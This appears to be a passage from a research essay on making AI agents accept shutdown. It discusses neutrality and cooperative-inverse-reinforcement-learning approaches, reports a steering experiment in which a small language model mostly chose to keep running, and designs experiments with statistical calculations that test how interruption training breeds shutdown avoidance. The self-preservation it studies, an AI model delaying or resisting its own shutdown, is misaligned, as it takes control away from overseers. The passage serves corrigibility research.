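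Thorstad objects that this kind of usefulness isn't what most people want. The agent in the example averages 1.5 coins, while one that always presses the button gets 2. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. Thorstad considers this a large loss to accept for protection against a danger that he thinks nobody has adequately demonstrated, though someone who thinks the danger is real may be willing to accept it.

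Neutrality is also different from acceptance. The neutral agent postpones its own shutdown half the time, which still counts as self-protection if behavior is the only test. The hope is that an agent with no preference for longer runs wouldn't give anything up to get one. The grid-world results are encouraging evidence that training can produce such an agent, but they don't show that a language model would stay neutral when it faced an unfamiliar kind of shutdown.

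Thorstad prefers to distinguish what an agent wants in general from what it wants once somebody has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found, but it drops the thing when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working but, once asked to stop, would rather stop than disobey. He also discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent is unsure what people want and treats their behavior as evidence of it. Such an agent would take a request to stop as a sign that something may be wrong.

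Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being a disaster worth −20. The average value is 0.79, so it goes ahead. It also believes people would ask it to stop in 90% of disasters but in only 5% of cases where the plan is fine. After a request, the chance of disaster rises to about 15% and the average value falls to about −2.2, so the agent does better to stop. If it believed people were just as likely to interrupt a good plan as a bad one, the request would not change its estimate of the risk and it would carry on. This approach therefore requires the agent to think that people know something it doesn't, which may be harder to maintain as systems become more capable.

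### Steering a finished model

In September 2026, Davaripour tried to change how Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, responds to shutdown without retraining it. He asked the model to choose between answers that accepted a shutdown and answers that left the process running. He used 24 training scenarios to calculate which change in the model's internal signals would most increase its preference for staying on. When a separate program detected that a new scenario was about shutdown and the model preferred to stay on, he shifted those signals in the opposite direction. He tried up to five strengths of this shift and kept the weakest one that changed the answer.

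The effect was tiny. Davaripour tested the method on 96 previously unused shutdown scenarios, presenting the two options in both orders. In the 72 scenarios that the detector recognised, the model chose to stay on in 84 answers. Steering changed two of these, which raised the share of all shutdown answers that accepted shutdown from 39.6% to 40.6%. In both cases, the model had already accepted shutdown when the options came in the other order, so steering may have tipped an undecided answer instead of overcoming a firm one.

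Steering changed none of the 192 answers to unrelated questions, so the method was selective. But it is a poor substitute for acceptance training, because it leaves the weights unchanged and the original preference returns as soon as someone turns the steering off. The model also only chose between written options and had no actual process to keep running.

### An experiment on interruption rates

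A direct test of the island inference would vary only how often a system meets avoidable interruptions. Researchers could train separate copies of a small agent or language model with interruptions in 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 5% of episodes. Each interruption would come with a warning and a chance to delay it at a small loss of reward. Since interrupted episodes are shorter, every copy should get the same number of training steps instead of the same number of episodes.

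Another set of copies would be interrupted at the same rates but without any warning. If these copies later avoided shutdown as often as the others, the cause would be something about the interruptions themselves rather than the chance to avoid a threat. Further sets could receive compensation or acceptance training. The researchers should also test all the copies before this training begins, because a language model may already have self-protective tendencies from pretraining.

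The final tests should use threats that none of the copies has met. An agent trained with a countdown clock might read an email saying that its project ends at noon, find that somebody is about to withdraw its password, or learn that a newer system will replace it. Each test should give the agent a realistic way to delay the stop. The researchers should also look for subtler self-protection, such as avoiding work that tends to end in a shutdown.

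If the island inference is right, copies trained without interruptions should rarely avoid one, and avoidance should become more common once interruptions are frequent enough for avoidance to help. If those copies resist unfamiliar threats as often as the interrupted ones, their resistance must come from pretraining, planning or a general habit of persistence, and removing threats from training won't prevent it. The interrupted copies may also avoid only the kind of interruption they trained with, which would suggest a narrow defence, like KataGo's defence against particular rings of stones.

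Small differences require many tests. To compare avoidance rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent runs in each condition is about:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the avoidance rates are 5% in one condition and 1% in the other, n is about 285 per condition. The expected number of avoidance cases is then about 14 in the first condition and three in the second.

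Running one trained model 285 times doesn't give 285 independent results, because any odd behavior it acquired in training would appear in every run. Similarly, 285 lizards measured on one island are a sample of only one island. Pilgrim and colleagues faced the same problem. They had 5,000 results from each market but treated them as ten, one for each separate population, because agents in a population inherit their instructions from one another. In eight of the ten populations that paid by the token, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

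How many separately trained copies the experiment needs depends on how much they differ. Let ρ be the share of the variation in avoidance that comes from differences between copies trained in the same way. Then k copies with m runs each are worth about this many independent runs:

effective runs = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.05, these combinations reach 285:

| Separately trained copies per condition | Runs per copy | Total runs per condition |
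|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 540 |
| 20 | 48 | 960 |
| 15 | 361 | 5,415 |
| 14 or fewer | No number is enough | – |

A pilot study would have to estimate ρ, since 0.05 is only a guess. Training 20 or 30 copies per condition is easy for a grid-world agent but very expensive for a large language model. Researchers could save money by starting every copy from the same pretrained model, but the results would then apply only to that model, as if all the islands had received their lizards from one mainland population.
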